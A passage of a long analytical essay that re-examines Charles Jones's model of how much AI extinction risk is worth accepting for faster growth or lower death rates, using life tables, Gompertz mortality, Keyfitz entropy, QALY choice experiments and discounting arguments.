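With average consumption at Jones's figure of $40,000, the second row describes someone who consumes about $23,000 a year and the last row someone who consumes about $74,000. The person who consumes less would accept more than three times as much extinction risk for the same growth. Extra consumption would improve their life more, and in the model they also have less to lose, because each year of their life contains less utility. Halving the death rate is worth almost the same to both, because it adds years in proportion to the years they already expect.

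The table also shows how the growth-only cutoff would change if Jones's estimate of v were wrong. If an average American valued a year of life at 3 years of consumption instead of 6, the cutoff would be 8.7 percent. At 12 years, it would be 2.6 percent.

At γ = 2, growth would justify more risk than a halved death rate would only for someone with v below about 0.2. Such a person would consume less than $7,000 a year and be close to the point where the formula counts life as worse than death. Jones cites an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v may never be that low. Anyone would give up at least a year's consumption to live through the year, because they would lose that consumption if they died. If v is therefore always at least 1, a halved death rate is the larger gain for everyone at γ = 2.

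Jones's prediction that poorer people would gamble more is less secure. It requires v to fall steeply as consumption falls, but the low estimates of how much payments for safety rise with income suggest that v rises instead. For someone with half the average consumption, Jones's formula values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. If payments for safety rise by only 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, the value is about 8 years, and Jones's rule for when to switch the AI off implies that this person should be more cautious than an average American.

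## Life tables: what a lower death rate adds to a lifetime

In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which is why it has so far justified an extinction risk of about 25 percent or more, whatever the value of γ. This doubling requires the yearly chance of dying to be the same at every age. In reality, people become more likely to die as they get older, so halving the death rate would add only about seven years to the life of a young or middle-aged adult.

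### How death rates rise with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz studied death records from Sweden, England and France. He found that between the ages of 20 and 60 the logarithm of the death rate rises in a straight line. As a formula, the death rate at age x is

μ(x) = α × e^(βx)

where α sets the overall level and β sets how fast the rate climbs. A rate that grows like this doubles over a fixed number of years, equal to 0.693/β. In rich countries the doubling takes roughly eight years or a little less. This pattern, the Gompertz law, is regular enough that Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2014), in *Individualizing Life Expectancy Estimates for Older Adults Using the Gompertz Law*, used it to convert older Americans' risk of dying into an estimate of how many years they had left.

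*Mortality of type 2 diabetes in Germany* (Kuss, Baumert et al., 2024) tested the law on 47 million Germans aged 30 or over with statutory health insurance. Among men without diabetes, the death rate in 2014 was 1.4 per 1,000 in the early forties, 10.8 in the early sixties and 64 in the early eighties. The paper's fitted curves imply that the rate doubles every 7.1 years for these men and every 6.0 years for women without diabetes.

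If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a 67-year-old man would have the death rate of a 60-year-old today, and at 77 he would have that of a 70-year-old today. He would in effect be seven years younger, but he would still age at the normal speed. On the fitted curve for men without diabetes, his remaining life expectancy would rise from about 17 years to about 23, the figure for a 60-year-old today. The gain is five and a half years rather than seven because some 60-year-olds die before they reach 67.

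At the German death rates for all men, with and without diabetes, a 40-year-old can expect to live about 39 more years. Halving the death rate at every age raises this to about 46 years. For an 80-year-old, it raises remaining life expectancy from 8 years to 12.

Diabetes is a real example of the opposite case, a higher death rate. A German woman in her early sixties with diabetes is about twice as likely to die within a year as a woman her age without it. If death rates stayed constant with age, this would roughly halve her remaining life expectancy. Kuss and colleagues estimate that the actual loss for a 60-year-old woman is 3.7 years. The Gompertz law would suggest five to six years, but the loss is smaller because the relative gap in death rates between people with and without diabetes narrows with age.

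### Keyfitz's entropy

Demographers have a standard measure of how much a lower death rate lengthens life. Keyfitz's entropy, named after the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1 percent at every age. If l(x) is the share of newborns who survive to age x, the entropy is

H = −∫ l(x) ln l(x) dx / ∫ l(x) dx

The denominator is life expectancy at birth. If every death rate falls by a small fraction ε, the share of people who reach age x rises from l to l^(1−ε), which is approximately l − ε × l × ln l. The change is a gain because ln l is negative when l is below 1. Adding up the gains over all ages gives ε times the numerator.

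More simply, the numerator is also the average number of years that people who die would have had left if they had been saved. *Changes in life expectancy and life span equality during the COVID-19 epidemic* (Okada and Nishiura, 2026) uses this interpretation for Japan. Entropy is this average loss per death divided by life expectancy.

In Jones's model, anyone saved from death can expect another 100 years, and life expectancy is also 100, so the entropy is 1. *Implications of clonality for ageing research*, which compares survival across plant species, associates this value with organisms that do not age. If everyone instead died on the same birthday, the entropy would be 0, and there would be no earlier deaths to prevent.

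Real populations are much closer to 0. *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* (Su and Canudas-Romo, 2024) traces entropy in a group of European countries from 1878 to 2018. Entropy fell throughout the period as deaths became concentrated in a narrower range of ages, except for jumps during the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Second World War.

The German curves for people without diabetes imply that a man loses about 10 years of remaining life on average when he dies, and a woman about 9. Dividing these losses by the life expectancies from the same curves, 80 and 85 years, gives entropies of 0.13 and 0.10. Cutting death rates by 1 percent therefore adds about a tenth of a year to a man's life expectancy, compared with a whole year in Jones's model.

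According to the medical website Peter Attia MD, Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated in a 2024 paper that Japanese men would need 9.5 percent lower death rates at every age to gain one year of life expectancy. At a life expectancy of about 81 years, that implies an entropy of 0.13, the same as for German men. The reported figure for Japanese women, 20.3 percent, looks too high, since the German women's curve suggests about 11 percent.

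Entropy gives exact results only for small changes. Cutting death rates by 1 percent 69 times in a row halves them, so one can estimate the effect of halving by applying entropy to each cut. Under the Gompertz law, each cut adds about a tenth of a year to a man's life, for a total of seven years. In Jones's model, each cut adds more than the one before, because the people it saves have longer lives ahead of them.

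### The cutoff for people who age

A simple calculation shows how much this matters for the extinction-risk cutoff. It assumes that each person lives to exactly their expected age, and that every year of life is equally good, as in the limiting formula that ignores consumption. At a discount rate of r, a remaining life of T years is worth

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

discounted years. At 1 percent, the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left are worth 33.0, and 47 years are worth 37.5. The cutoff is 1 − 33.0/37.5, or 12 percent.

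The next table gives the results for three ages. For a newborn, it assumes that death rates double every 7.7 years of age, so halving them raises life expectancy from 80 to 87.7. The discount rate reflects only impatience, because the lifespan already accounts for the risk of death. The right-hand columns give the cutoff when growth rises from 2 to 10 percent and lifespans stay the same, with γ = 2 and v = 6. The 4.9 percent figure is Jones's, and the others were calculated for comparison.

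| Person | Halved death rate, no discounting | 1% discounting | 3% discounting | 10% growth, no discounting | 1% discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant death rate (100 → 200 years) | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Newborn (80 → 87.7 years) | 9% | 6% | 2% | 5.4% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 40-year-old (40 → 47 years left) | 15% | 12% | 7.5% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
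| 80-year-old (8 → 12 years left) | 33% | 32% | 29% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

For a 40-year-old who discounts at 1 percent, a realistic age pattern of mortality lowers the acceptable risk from 25 to 12 percent. For a newborn it falls to 6 percent, because the extra years are 80 years away. These results assume a fixed lifespan, but this makes little difference. With the full range of ages at which German men die, the 40-year-old's acceptable risk is still 12 percent at a 1 percent discount rate, and it rises only from 7.5 to 8 percent at a 3 percent rate.

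Jones's 50 percent cutoff for a society with a fixed number of births and no discounting falls to 9 percent in the same way.

Discounting also changes the comparison with growth. At a 3 percent discount rate, a newborn should accept almost three times as much risk for 10 percent growth as for a halved death rate. At 1 percent, the two risks are nearly equal. A 40-year-old still gains more from the lower death rate, but only slightly more at 3 percent.

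These figures assume that γ is 2, which favours Jones's ranking. With a constant death rate and 1 percent discounting, halving the death rate justified more risk than 10 percent growth whenever γ was above about 1.08. That threshold rises to about 1.33 for the 40-year-old and almost 2 for the newborn. Layard and colleagues estimated γ at 1.26 from life-satisfaction surveys, which would make growth the larger gain for both. So the claim that mortality matters more than consumption depends on γ much more than Jones's model suggests, at least when the medical advance halves the death rate.

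In Jones's model, everyone has the same expected future, so everyone should accept the same risk for better medicine. When the model accounts for aging, the old have the most reason to accept that risk. An 80-year-old would gain only four years of life from better medicine, but would risk losing only the eight years they have left.

At 1 percent discounting, the 40-year-old reaches Jones's 25 percent if medicine raises life expectancy from 80 to about 98. For that, death rates at every age would have to fall by about five sixths under the Gompertz law. For a newborn to reach 25 percent, life expectancy would have to rise to more than 130.

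### What it would take to double a life

Lowering death rates without slowing ageing is a very inefficient way to extend life. If each halving of death rates adds 7.7 years, doubling a life expectancy of 80 takes more than ten halvings, which would bring death rates at every age to less than a thousandth of their present level. Cutting death rates by nine tenths at every age would add only about 23 years to the life expectancy of a 40-year-old man.

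Slowing ageing lengthens life far more. If death rates started from the same low level but doubled every 14 years of age instead of every 7, life expectancy at birth on the curve for German men without diabetes would be about 146 years instead of 80. If ageing stopped altogether, the death rate would be the same at every age, and halving it would double life expectancy. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years rests on this kind of assumption.

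Jones's example therefore assumes a medical advance that sounds moderate, a halved death rate, but gives it the effect of a therapy that slows ageing to half speed or less, and these assumptions are hard to reconcile. Readers who think AI will produce such a therapy can keep a cutoff of 25 percent or more, but those who expect better treatments for cancer and heart disease should use something closer to 12 percent for a 40-year-old.

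Animal experiments suggest that the speed of ageing is not fixed. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longevity research, reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. It also describes work on clearing old cells that have stopped functioning and on reprogramming cells to a younger state. Nobody has shown that any of these methods greatly extends human life, and humans, who already live much longer than worms, may gain less from them.

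### How much longer people might live

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could double the human lifespan. He argued that life expectancy had already risen from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so reaching 150 would be "on trend" (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). At Davos in January 2025, he said the doubling might take only five to ten years (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). He reasoned that ordinary science might double lifespans in a century and that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years.

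In September 2026 Amodei again predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has gone further, predicting major medical breakthroughs within 18 months (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026).

Curing most diseases would not double lifespans if ageing itself continued, because people who survived cancer would die a few years later of something else. Amodei's historical argument also has a weakness, because much of the twentieth-century gain came from saving children. For Swiss people born between 1900 and 1938, nearly half of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer deaths before the age of five (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy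 gains*). A child saved from an infection gains most of a lifetime, but so few children now die in rich countries that a second doubling would have to come from lower death rates in old age.

Many demographers doubt that it will happen this century. Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with the United States and Hong Kong. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that improvements in life expectancy slowed in almost all of them. Olshansky regards this as confirmation of a prediction he had made 34 years earlier. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a collection of responses from longevity researchers, cites a calculation that a life expectancy of 110 would require eliminating most of the major causes of death.

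Later research supports part of this conclusion. Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In these forecasts, the highest national life expectancy rises by 0.22 to 0.29 years with each birth year, compared with 0.46 years for people born between 1900 and 1938. If the old trend had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but no group in the forecasts reaches that average. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the gains would be slower than in the past.

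*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. Across 450 regions of Western Europe, men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s but by only 55 days in 2018–2019, while women's yearly gain fell from 72 days to 35. But life expectancy kept rising in the regions where it was highest, by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. If there is a biological limit, these regions show little sign of approaching it. The slowdown elsewhere was closely associated with deaths between 55 and 74, many of which better health care and healthier habits could presumably prevent.

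None of this research rules out a large effect from AI. The forecasts extend past trends, which include no treatment that slows human ageing. In an interview for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), Harvard biologist William Mair accepts that radical life extension is implausible unless medicine can slow ageing, but points out that many organisms can slow their own. The demographers and Amodei therefore disagree more about whether anyone will soon double lifespans than about what doing so would require.

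There are also positions in between. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), an early argument for indefinite life extension, describes the biologist David Sinclair as a moderate who expected medicine to lengthen life by perhaps 30 percent. The next table shows what each possibility would justify for a 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 80, using the same calculation as before and ignoring consumption.

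| Age the person would reach with AI | No discounting | 1% discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 (death rates halve) | 15% | 12% | 7.5% |
| 104 (lifespans rise by 30 percent) | 37.5% | 30% | 18% |
| 110 (most major causes of death disappear) | 43% | 35% | 20% |
| 150 (Amodei's suggestion) | 64% | 51% | 27% |

If Amodei is right, Jones's 25 percent is too low for this 40-year-old, even with 3 percent discounting. But at that discount rate, a newborn's cutoff for a lifespan of 150 is only 8 percent. The 40-year-old's cutoff varies by a factor of about four across the range of medical forecasts, so biology matters at least as much to the answer as most of the model's economic assumptions.

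### Delay and progress without AI

Even a successful AI would need time to lower death rates. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that drug-company executives and medical experts doubt the ten-year timetable, because AI cannot skip clinical trials and regulatory approval. Treatments for ageing could be especially slow to test, since the most convincing evidence would be that people live longer.

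In Jones's setting, counting only mortality, a life without AI is worth 50 discounted years and a life with an immediately halved death rate is worth 66.7. If the lower rate arrives after 20 years, the years before it are worth 16.5 and the years after it 44.7, for a total of 61.2. The cutoff is then 1 − 50/61.2, or 18 percent, compared with 25 percent when the rate halves immediately. With a delay of 50 years, it is 11 percent.

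Progress that would have happened without AI lowers the cutoff further, because only the additional gain from AI can justify the risk. Under the Gompertz law, halving death rates adds about seven years of life for German men and six for German women. According to Bonnet and colleagues, average life expectancy in Western Europe's regions rose by 65 days a year for men and 40 for women in the 2010s. At that pace, ordinary progress would produce the same gain in about 40 years for men and 55 for women.

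The next table combines the two effects. It keeps Jones's constant death rate and treats each improvement, whether from AI or from ordinary progress, as a single drop to half the present level.

| When AI halves the death rate | No progress without AI | Same drop after 55 years without AI | Same drop after 40 years without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| After 10 years | 21% | 13% | 10% |
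| After 20 years | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| After 50 years | 11% | 1% | 0% |

If AI took 20 years to halve death rates and ordinary medicine would have taken 40, the acceptable risk would be 6 percent, about a quarter of the original figure. That is only slightly more than the 4.9 percent acceptable for 10 percent growth, although the growth could also come late.

This objection is weaker if AI slows ageing, since recent progress gives little reason to think that ordinary medicine would soon do the same. Ten years of ordinary gains would add two or three years to a newborn's life expectancy, far less than the 70 years in Amodei's forecast.

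When death rates rise with age, delay matters much more to the old than to the young. On the German rates, a 40-year-old man gains about 6.8 years if death rates halve today and 5.5 if they halve in 20 years. He loses little by waiting because he is unlikely to die before 60. An 80-year-old man gains about four years from an immediate halving but only one if it takes ten years, and he has about a one-in-fifty chance of living another 20 years. The oldest people, who have the strongest reason to accept a risk for better medicine, are therefore also the least likely to live to receive it.

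## Choice experiments: whether extra years also lose value

Jones told Stanford GSB Insights that mortality gains raise the existential risk people are willing to accept from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. This happens because his model adds up the value of each year of life. Apart from discounting, a person's 150th year adds as much to the total as their 30th, while extra consumption quickly loses value. If extra years also lose value, the mortality gain will shrink.

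A person who adds up years of life without discounting is indifferent to gambles that leave their life expectancy unchanged. With 40 years left, they would be equally willing to keep those years or toss a coin for 80 years or immediate death. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suspects that few people would accept such a toss, and that some would refuse even if the prize included an extra $10,000 or one more year of life.

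The kind of formula that describes consumption can also describe this reluctance. Suppose that having T years left is worth T^(1−k), where k is the curvature over life-years. With k = 0, every year counts equally. With k = 0.5, a life has to be four times as long to be twice as good. The highest acceptable risk for a longer life is then

cutoff = 1 − (years left without AI / years left with AI)^(1−k)

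A k of only about 0.02 is enough to make someone refuse Bostrom's toss even with the extra year, so his example shows that years lose some value but not how much.

### Gambles and trades with years of life

Health economists have measured k because they compare treatments in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. They usually treat ten QALYs as ten times as good as one.

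*QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compares the two main methods. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome, such as 20 years with back pain, and a treatment that brings 20 years of full health if it works and death if it fails. The researcher varies the chance of success until the person finds the two options equally good. In a time trade-off, which involves no risk, the person says how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years with back pain.

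A gamble measures k directly if all the years on offer are healthy. Bleichrodt and Pinto's *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* cites a 1994 study of testicular cancer patients. The median patient was indifferent between four healthy years for certain and an even chance of ten healthy years or death. A patient who valued every year equally would have accepted up to a 60 percent risk of death for the chance of ten years. Accepting only 50 percent implies a k of 0.24.

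The patients may have been pessimistic about the odds. If they treated a 50 percent chance of survival as 40 percent, their answers would fit a k of zero. Bleichrodt and Pinto designed an experiment that works even when people misjudge probabilities. They asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having one of two equally likely diseases. One treatment would give them 55 years of life if they had the first disease and none if they had the second. The other would give them 45 years if they had the first, and each student chose how many years it would have to give them if they had the second for the two treatments to be equally good.

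Each answer became the starting point for the next question, for six rounds. Each step makes up for the same loss of ten years, so all the steps have equal value to the student. The median first step was 2.3 years and the median last step was 5.3, so the years from about 17 to 23 were worth no more than the first 2.3. The average k was 0.26. When 32 other students considered years with back pain or migraine, the averages were 0.19 for back pain and 0.25 for migraine.

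Larger samples show more curvature. In *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues used time trade-offs to value 43 health states with 977 Spanish adults. They then tried to predict how 300 others would choose between sequences of good and bad health. Counting every year equally gave significantly wrong predictions for 34 of the 41 states they tested. With a k of 0.35, the predictions were significantly wrong for only nine.

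In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 people each made 30 to 40 online choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without. The overall estimate of k was about 0.59, but estimates ranged from 0.35 when the survey gave lifespans in years to 0.60 when it gave them in days.

The table puts these estimates into the formula for a 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 80, with no discounting. The studies do not report the resulting percentages.

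| k | Source | 47 years left (death rates halve) | 80 years left (doubled) | 1,400 years left (Bostrom's assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple addition | 15% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.26 | Bleichrodt and Pinto | 11% | 40% | 93% |
| 0.35 | Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues | 10% | 36% | 90% |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 8% | 29% | 83% |
| 0.59 | *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* | 6% | 25% | 77% |

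By these estimates, extra years lose value much more slowly than consumption does at γ = 2. Even the highest k only halves the acceptable risk for a doubled lifespan.

People may also judge a lifespan by comparing it with the one they expect. Lipman and colleagues told 99 students in Rotterdam to assume they would live to 70 in perfect health, then offered them gambles on dying earlier or later. The students gave considerably more weight to lost years than to gained ones. If a lost year counts twice as much as a gained one, the risk of death a person would accept for a doubled lifespan falls from 50 to 33 percent, even if extra years don't lose value.

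### Bostrom's version

Bostrom uses a k of 0.26 in his main calculations and tries values from 0.15 to 0.35. He applies it to total discounted QALYs, so gains in quality of life lose value in the same way as gains in length. Treating Jones's discounted years the same way lowers the cutoff for a halved death rate from 25 to 19 percent.

Curvature has only a modest effect on when Bostrom would launch superintelligence. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives waiting times for a 3 percent discount rate and a life after AI that is twice as good as life today. If the extinction risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, adding curvature lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at the same rate, the best policy changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 1.1 years. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves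 every year, the best delay grows from 3.2 years to 3.6.

The changes are small because safety progress soon reduces the risk to a level the more cautious planner accepts. In the first example, this takes an extra 1.7 years, which reduce the remaining risk by about a sixth.

### Lives longer than anyone has lived

No participant in these experiments chose between 40 years and 1,400. The median answers in Barcelona were at most about 25 years. The Spanish adults considered periods of about ten years and compared sequences that differed only in the first year.

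This matters because different curves can fit the same short range. A curve in which each year is worth about 4.6 percent less than the one before fits Bleichrodt and Pinto's data about as well as the formula with k does. If that curve continued, a 40-year-old should accept a risk of only 14 percent for a doubled lifespan, compared with 40 percent at k = 0.26. For 1,400 years, the acceptable risk would be 16 percent instead of 93 percent.

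Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues found that the formula that includes k fit the data clearly better, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for preferring it. But the formula implies that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health, however long they have left. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked British adults to value living with arthritis for ten years and for the rest of their expected lives. People tended to give lower values for the longer period, which means they would give up a larger share of a longer life. Discounting later years by a fixed yearly percentage predicts this pattern.

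Economists also discount the future by a fixed yearly percentage, so the students' answers may reflect impatience rather than a falling value of extra years. Bostrom applies a k of 0.26 to years he has already discounted at 3 percent, which probably counts some of the impatience twice. Correcting for this could weaken Jones's result, though. If impatience explains all the students' answers, the discount rate in his model should be 4.6 percent instead of 1 percent, and the cutoff for a halved death rate falls from 25 to 9 percent.

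*Evidence on Individual Preferences for Longevity Risk* (Delprat, Leroux and Michaud, 2013) asked about ages closer to those at stake. It surveyed 1,425 Americans aged 40 to 60 and told them to assume that their health and standard of living would stay the same every year. The first question offered a choice between living to 80 for certain and an even chance of dying at 70 or 90. The second question changed the gamble to an even chance of dying at 65 or 95.

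| Preference | 70 or 90 | 65 or 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Living to 80 for certain | 38% | 59% |
| The gamble | 35% | 19% |
| Indifferent | 26% | 22% |

Follow-up questions varied the certain age until people switched, which measured how strongly they disliked the risk. On average, each additional year was worth about 0.9 percent less than the one before. This average leaves out people who never switched, so it may miss the strongest preferences. For a 51-year-old who would otherwise live to 80, it corresponds to a k of about 0.26, the same as in Barcelona. If the value of each additional year keeps falling by 0.9 percent, a 40-year-old should accept a risk of 41 percent for a doubled lifespan and 70 percent for 1,400 years.

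Two quite different sets of questions therefore give an acceptable risk of around 40 percent for a doubled lifespan, provided the students' answers don't mainly reflect discounting. No experiment supports a precise figure for 1,400 years.

A k above 1 would change the comparison completely. The value of a lifespan would then fall without limit as it approached zero years, so nobody would accept any risk of death. Bleichrodt and Pinto exclude this case because people do accept such risks. Adding a constant to the formula, as Jones does for consumption, would avoid this problem, but the value of longevity would then have a ceiling as well. Suppose that k is 2, that having 40 years left is worth 6, and that living for ever is worth 7. Doubling the 40 years would justify a 7.7 percent risk of death, and immortality would justify only 14 percent. With γ = 2, doubling consumption and making it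 infinite would justify the same two risks for someone whose consumption would otherwise never grow.

Such a formula would also imply that anyone with less than about six years left would be better off dead. But the cancer patients who turned down risky treatments to keep four certain years evidently thought those years were worth living.

### Separating two kinds of risk aversion

Jones's model has a parameter, γ, for how people feel about uneven consumption, but none for how they feel about taking risks with their lives. Economists have added one in at least two ways, and both make consumption more important relative to mortality.

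The economist Antoine Bommier first adds up utility over a whole life, as Jones does, then applies an increasing function G to the total. If G is a straight line, nothing changes. If G flattens as the total rises, the person prefers a certain life of 80 years over an even chance of living to 70 or 90. Delprat and colleagues used this theory to interpret their survey. As indirect support, they note that it fits how the value of a year of life changes with age.

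G reduces the value of better years as well as extra ones, but it also changes the comparison between them because it lowers the utility inferred from what people pay for safety. Part of each payment now reflects a special aversion to dying early, so less utility per year is needed to explain the same price. If G has a curvature of 0.26, the utility of an average American's year drops from 6 to about 4.4. The ceiling is then further away in proportion, so higher consumption can improve life more.

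For a 40-year-old with γ = 2 and 1 percent discounting, these effects almost cancel for growth. The acceptable risk for 10 percent growth falls only from 6.5 to 6.3 percent, while the acceptable risk for a halved death rate falls from 12 to 9 percent. If G has a curvature of 0.5, both acceptable risks are about 6 percent. Bommier's theory can therefore remove the advantage of the mortality gain, but only with more aversion than Delprat and colleagues found on average.

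Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll instead use a recursive formula, in which a person's welfare today depends on today's consumption and on the welfare they expect from tomorrow onwards. The formula has separate parameters for the person's willingness to move consumption between years and their aversion to the risk of death.

In the simplest version of such preferences, the value of a life is proportional to consumption. A 1 percent chance of death is then as bad as losing a fixed percentage of consumption, the same for rich and poor. If that percentage is 6, which matches Jones's value of a year of life, a permanent doubling of consumption justifies a risk of 11 percent, and a 55-fold rise justifies 49 percent. Jones's utility function with γ = 2 gives 7.7 and 14 percent for the same gains.

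This favours consumption much more strongly than Bommier's theory, because the value of better living standards no longer has an upper limit. It also fits the evidence on how payments for safety rise with income better than Jones's formula does. When income rises by 1 percent, it predicts that payments rise by 1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in Jones's formula at γ = 2 and about 0.6 percent in the data.

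### Whether people want much longer lives

Someone who doesn't want to live to 150 has no reason to accept any risk for the chance to do so. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 percent of American adults said they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or beyond, and 38 percent said they would. About two thirds thought most other people would want the treatments.

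Taken literally, such a preference limits the mortality gain. A 40-year-old who expects to reach 80 and sees no value in living past 90 would value at most ten extra years from any medical advance. Without discounting, those years would justify at most a 20 percent extinction risk, even if AI could extend life to 1,000.

People may decline extra decades because they imagine spending them frail or alone. Bostrom discusses the idea that life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years, so further years add little. He thinks this idea is misguided here because advanced AI could remove the deprivations that now come with old age. But fear of frailty probably doesn't explain the results of the choice experiments. Bleichrodt and Pinto point out that if students had expected their health to decline despite the instructions, the value of years should have fallen faster for those promised good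 health than for those told to imagine back pain or migraine, but it fell no faster.

Surveys of desired lifespan also ask people to decide decades in advance how long they want to live. A 40-year-old who names 90 as the ideal age may want more years on reaching it. And a person who says yes to living to 120 has not said what risk they would take to get there, which we need to know to calculate a cutoff. The gambles are more informative because every option requires giving something up.

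Choices also differed by income. In the American survey, 45 percent of people with household incomes above $50,000 chose living to 80 for certain over the gamble on 70 or 90, compared with 25 percent of those below $25,000, 43 percent of whom preferred the gamble. This gives some support to Jones's prediction that poorer people would be more willing to take a chance on AI, although the gamble here offered more years instead of more consumption. Patients can accept or refuse a risky treatment individually, but everyone would face the same extinction risk from AI.

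## Welfare theory: discounting, births and whose lives count

Everyone alive would share the extinction risk from AI, and extinction would also prevent any future births. The planner in Jones's model takes those future people into account, because total welfare includes the utility of everyone alive at every date. A planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk when AI only makes people richer, but far more when AI also lowers death rates.

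### Giving the future more weight

In the baseline, ρ − b (time preference minus the birth rate) is 1 percent. To give the future more weight, Jones lowers it to −0.45 percent. A negative value means births add to the future population faster than impatience reduces the value of later years. Deaths still keep the effective discount rate above zero, at 0.55 percent without AI. Halving the death rate lowers it to 0.05 percent.

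Suppose that AI delivers infinite consumption but leaves death rates alone, and that γ = 2. Living at the ceiling of 7 for ever is now worth 7 / 0.0055 = 1,272.7, and the shortfall under ordinary growth is worth 1 / 0.0255 = 39.2. This gives

- welfare without AI: 1,272.7 − 39.2 = 1,233.5
- welfare with a singularity: 1,272.7
- cutoff: 1 − 1,233.5 / 1,272.7 = 3.1 percent

At the baseline discount rate the cutoff was 7.1 percent, but it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. A patient planner cares mostly about distant years, when ordinary growth will have brought people close to the ceiling anyway. Jones compares this result with the argument of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, since the planner would be gambling with an endless future for a limited gain.

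If the singularity also halves the death rate, living at the ceiling is worth 7 / 0.0005 = 14,000. The cutoff is then 1 − 1,233.5 / 14,000, or 91 percent, compared with 30 percent at the baseline discount rate. The first and last rows of the next table are Jones's two cases, and the rows between them come from his formula.

| ρ − b | Effective discount rate without AI | Effective discount rate with a halved death rate | Cutoff for a singularity | Cutoff for a singularity that also halves the death rate |
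|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 6.1% | 37% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.25% | 0.75% | 0.25% | 3.9% | 68% |
| −0.45% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 3.1% | 91% |

In every row, the medical advance lowers the effective discount rate by half a percentage point, but the effect depends on the starting level. Going from 2 to 1.5 percent makes an endless stream of welfare a third more valuable, while going from 0.55 to 0.05 percent makes it 11 times as valuable. At ρ − b = −0.5 percent, welfare with AI would be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

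Suppose that without AI, births and deaths would both be 1 percent a year, so the population would stay constant. If AI halves the death rate, the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever, and eight billion people become 1.2 trillion after a thousand years. Time preference, at 0.55 percent a year, barely offsets that growth. The 91 percent figure therefore depends on a population that grows without limit.

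The result does not seem to hold in the later version of the model that Houlden describes, which discounts later generations and each person's own later years at separate rates. Jones notes in his August 2025 slides that people would accept a 25 percent risk to halve death rates even if the social discount rate fell to zero. If the number of births stays the same, longer lives benefit every generation in the same proportion. Giving later generations more weight then raises welfare with and without AI by the same proportion, so the cutoff doesn't change.

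Heavier discounting lowers the value of longer lives relative to faster growth. *The Paradox of Doom* cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, whereas macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent. With ρ − b at 5 percent and γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 8.6 percent for a halved death rate and 5.7 percent for 10 percent growth. With ρ − b at 33 percent, the cutoffs are 1.5 and 2.8 percent, so growth becomes the larger gain. The ranking changes when ρ − b is about 9 percent. A rate of 33 percent seems far too high for a decision about humanity's future, but Jones's ranking requires a planner more patient than the people in those experiments.

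### What happens to births

Jones holds births constant as a share of the population. If births and deaths are both 1 percent a year, the average person lives for 100 years and the average couple has two children. If the death rate halves, the average person lives for 200 years and keeps having children at the same yearly rate throughout life, so the average couple has four.

Couples might instead have fewer children per year, so that the population grows no faster than it would have without AI. The birth rate must then fall by as much as the death rate, and the effective discount rate becomes

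ρ − (b − 0.5%) + (m₀ − 0.5%) = ρ − b + m₀

The two changes cancel, so total welfare no longer depends on the death rate. With γ = 2, the cutoff for an AI that halves the death rate and raises growth to 10 percent returns to 4.9 percent, the same as for an AI that only raises growth. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, the planner would accept no extinction risk. Jones does not report this case, but it follows from his formula.

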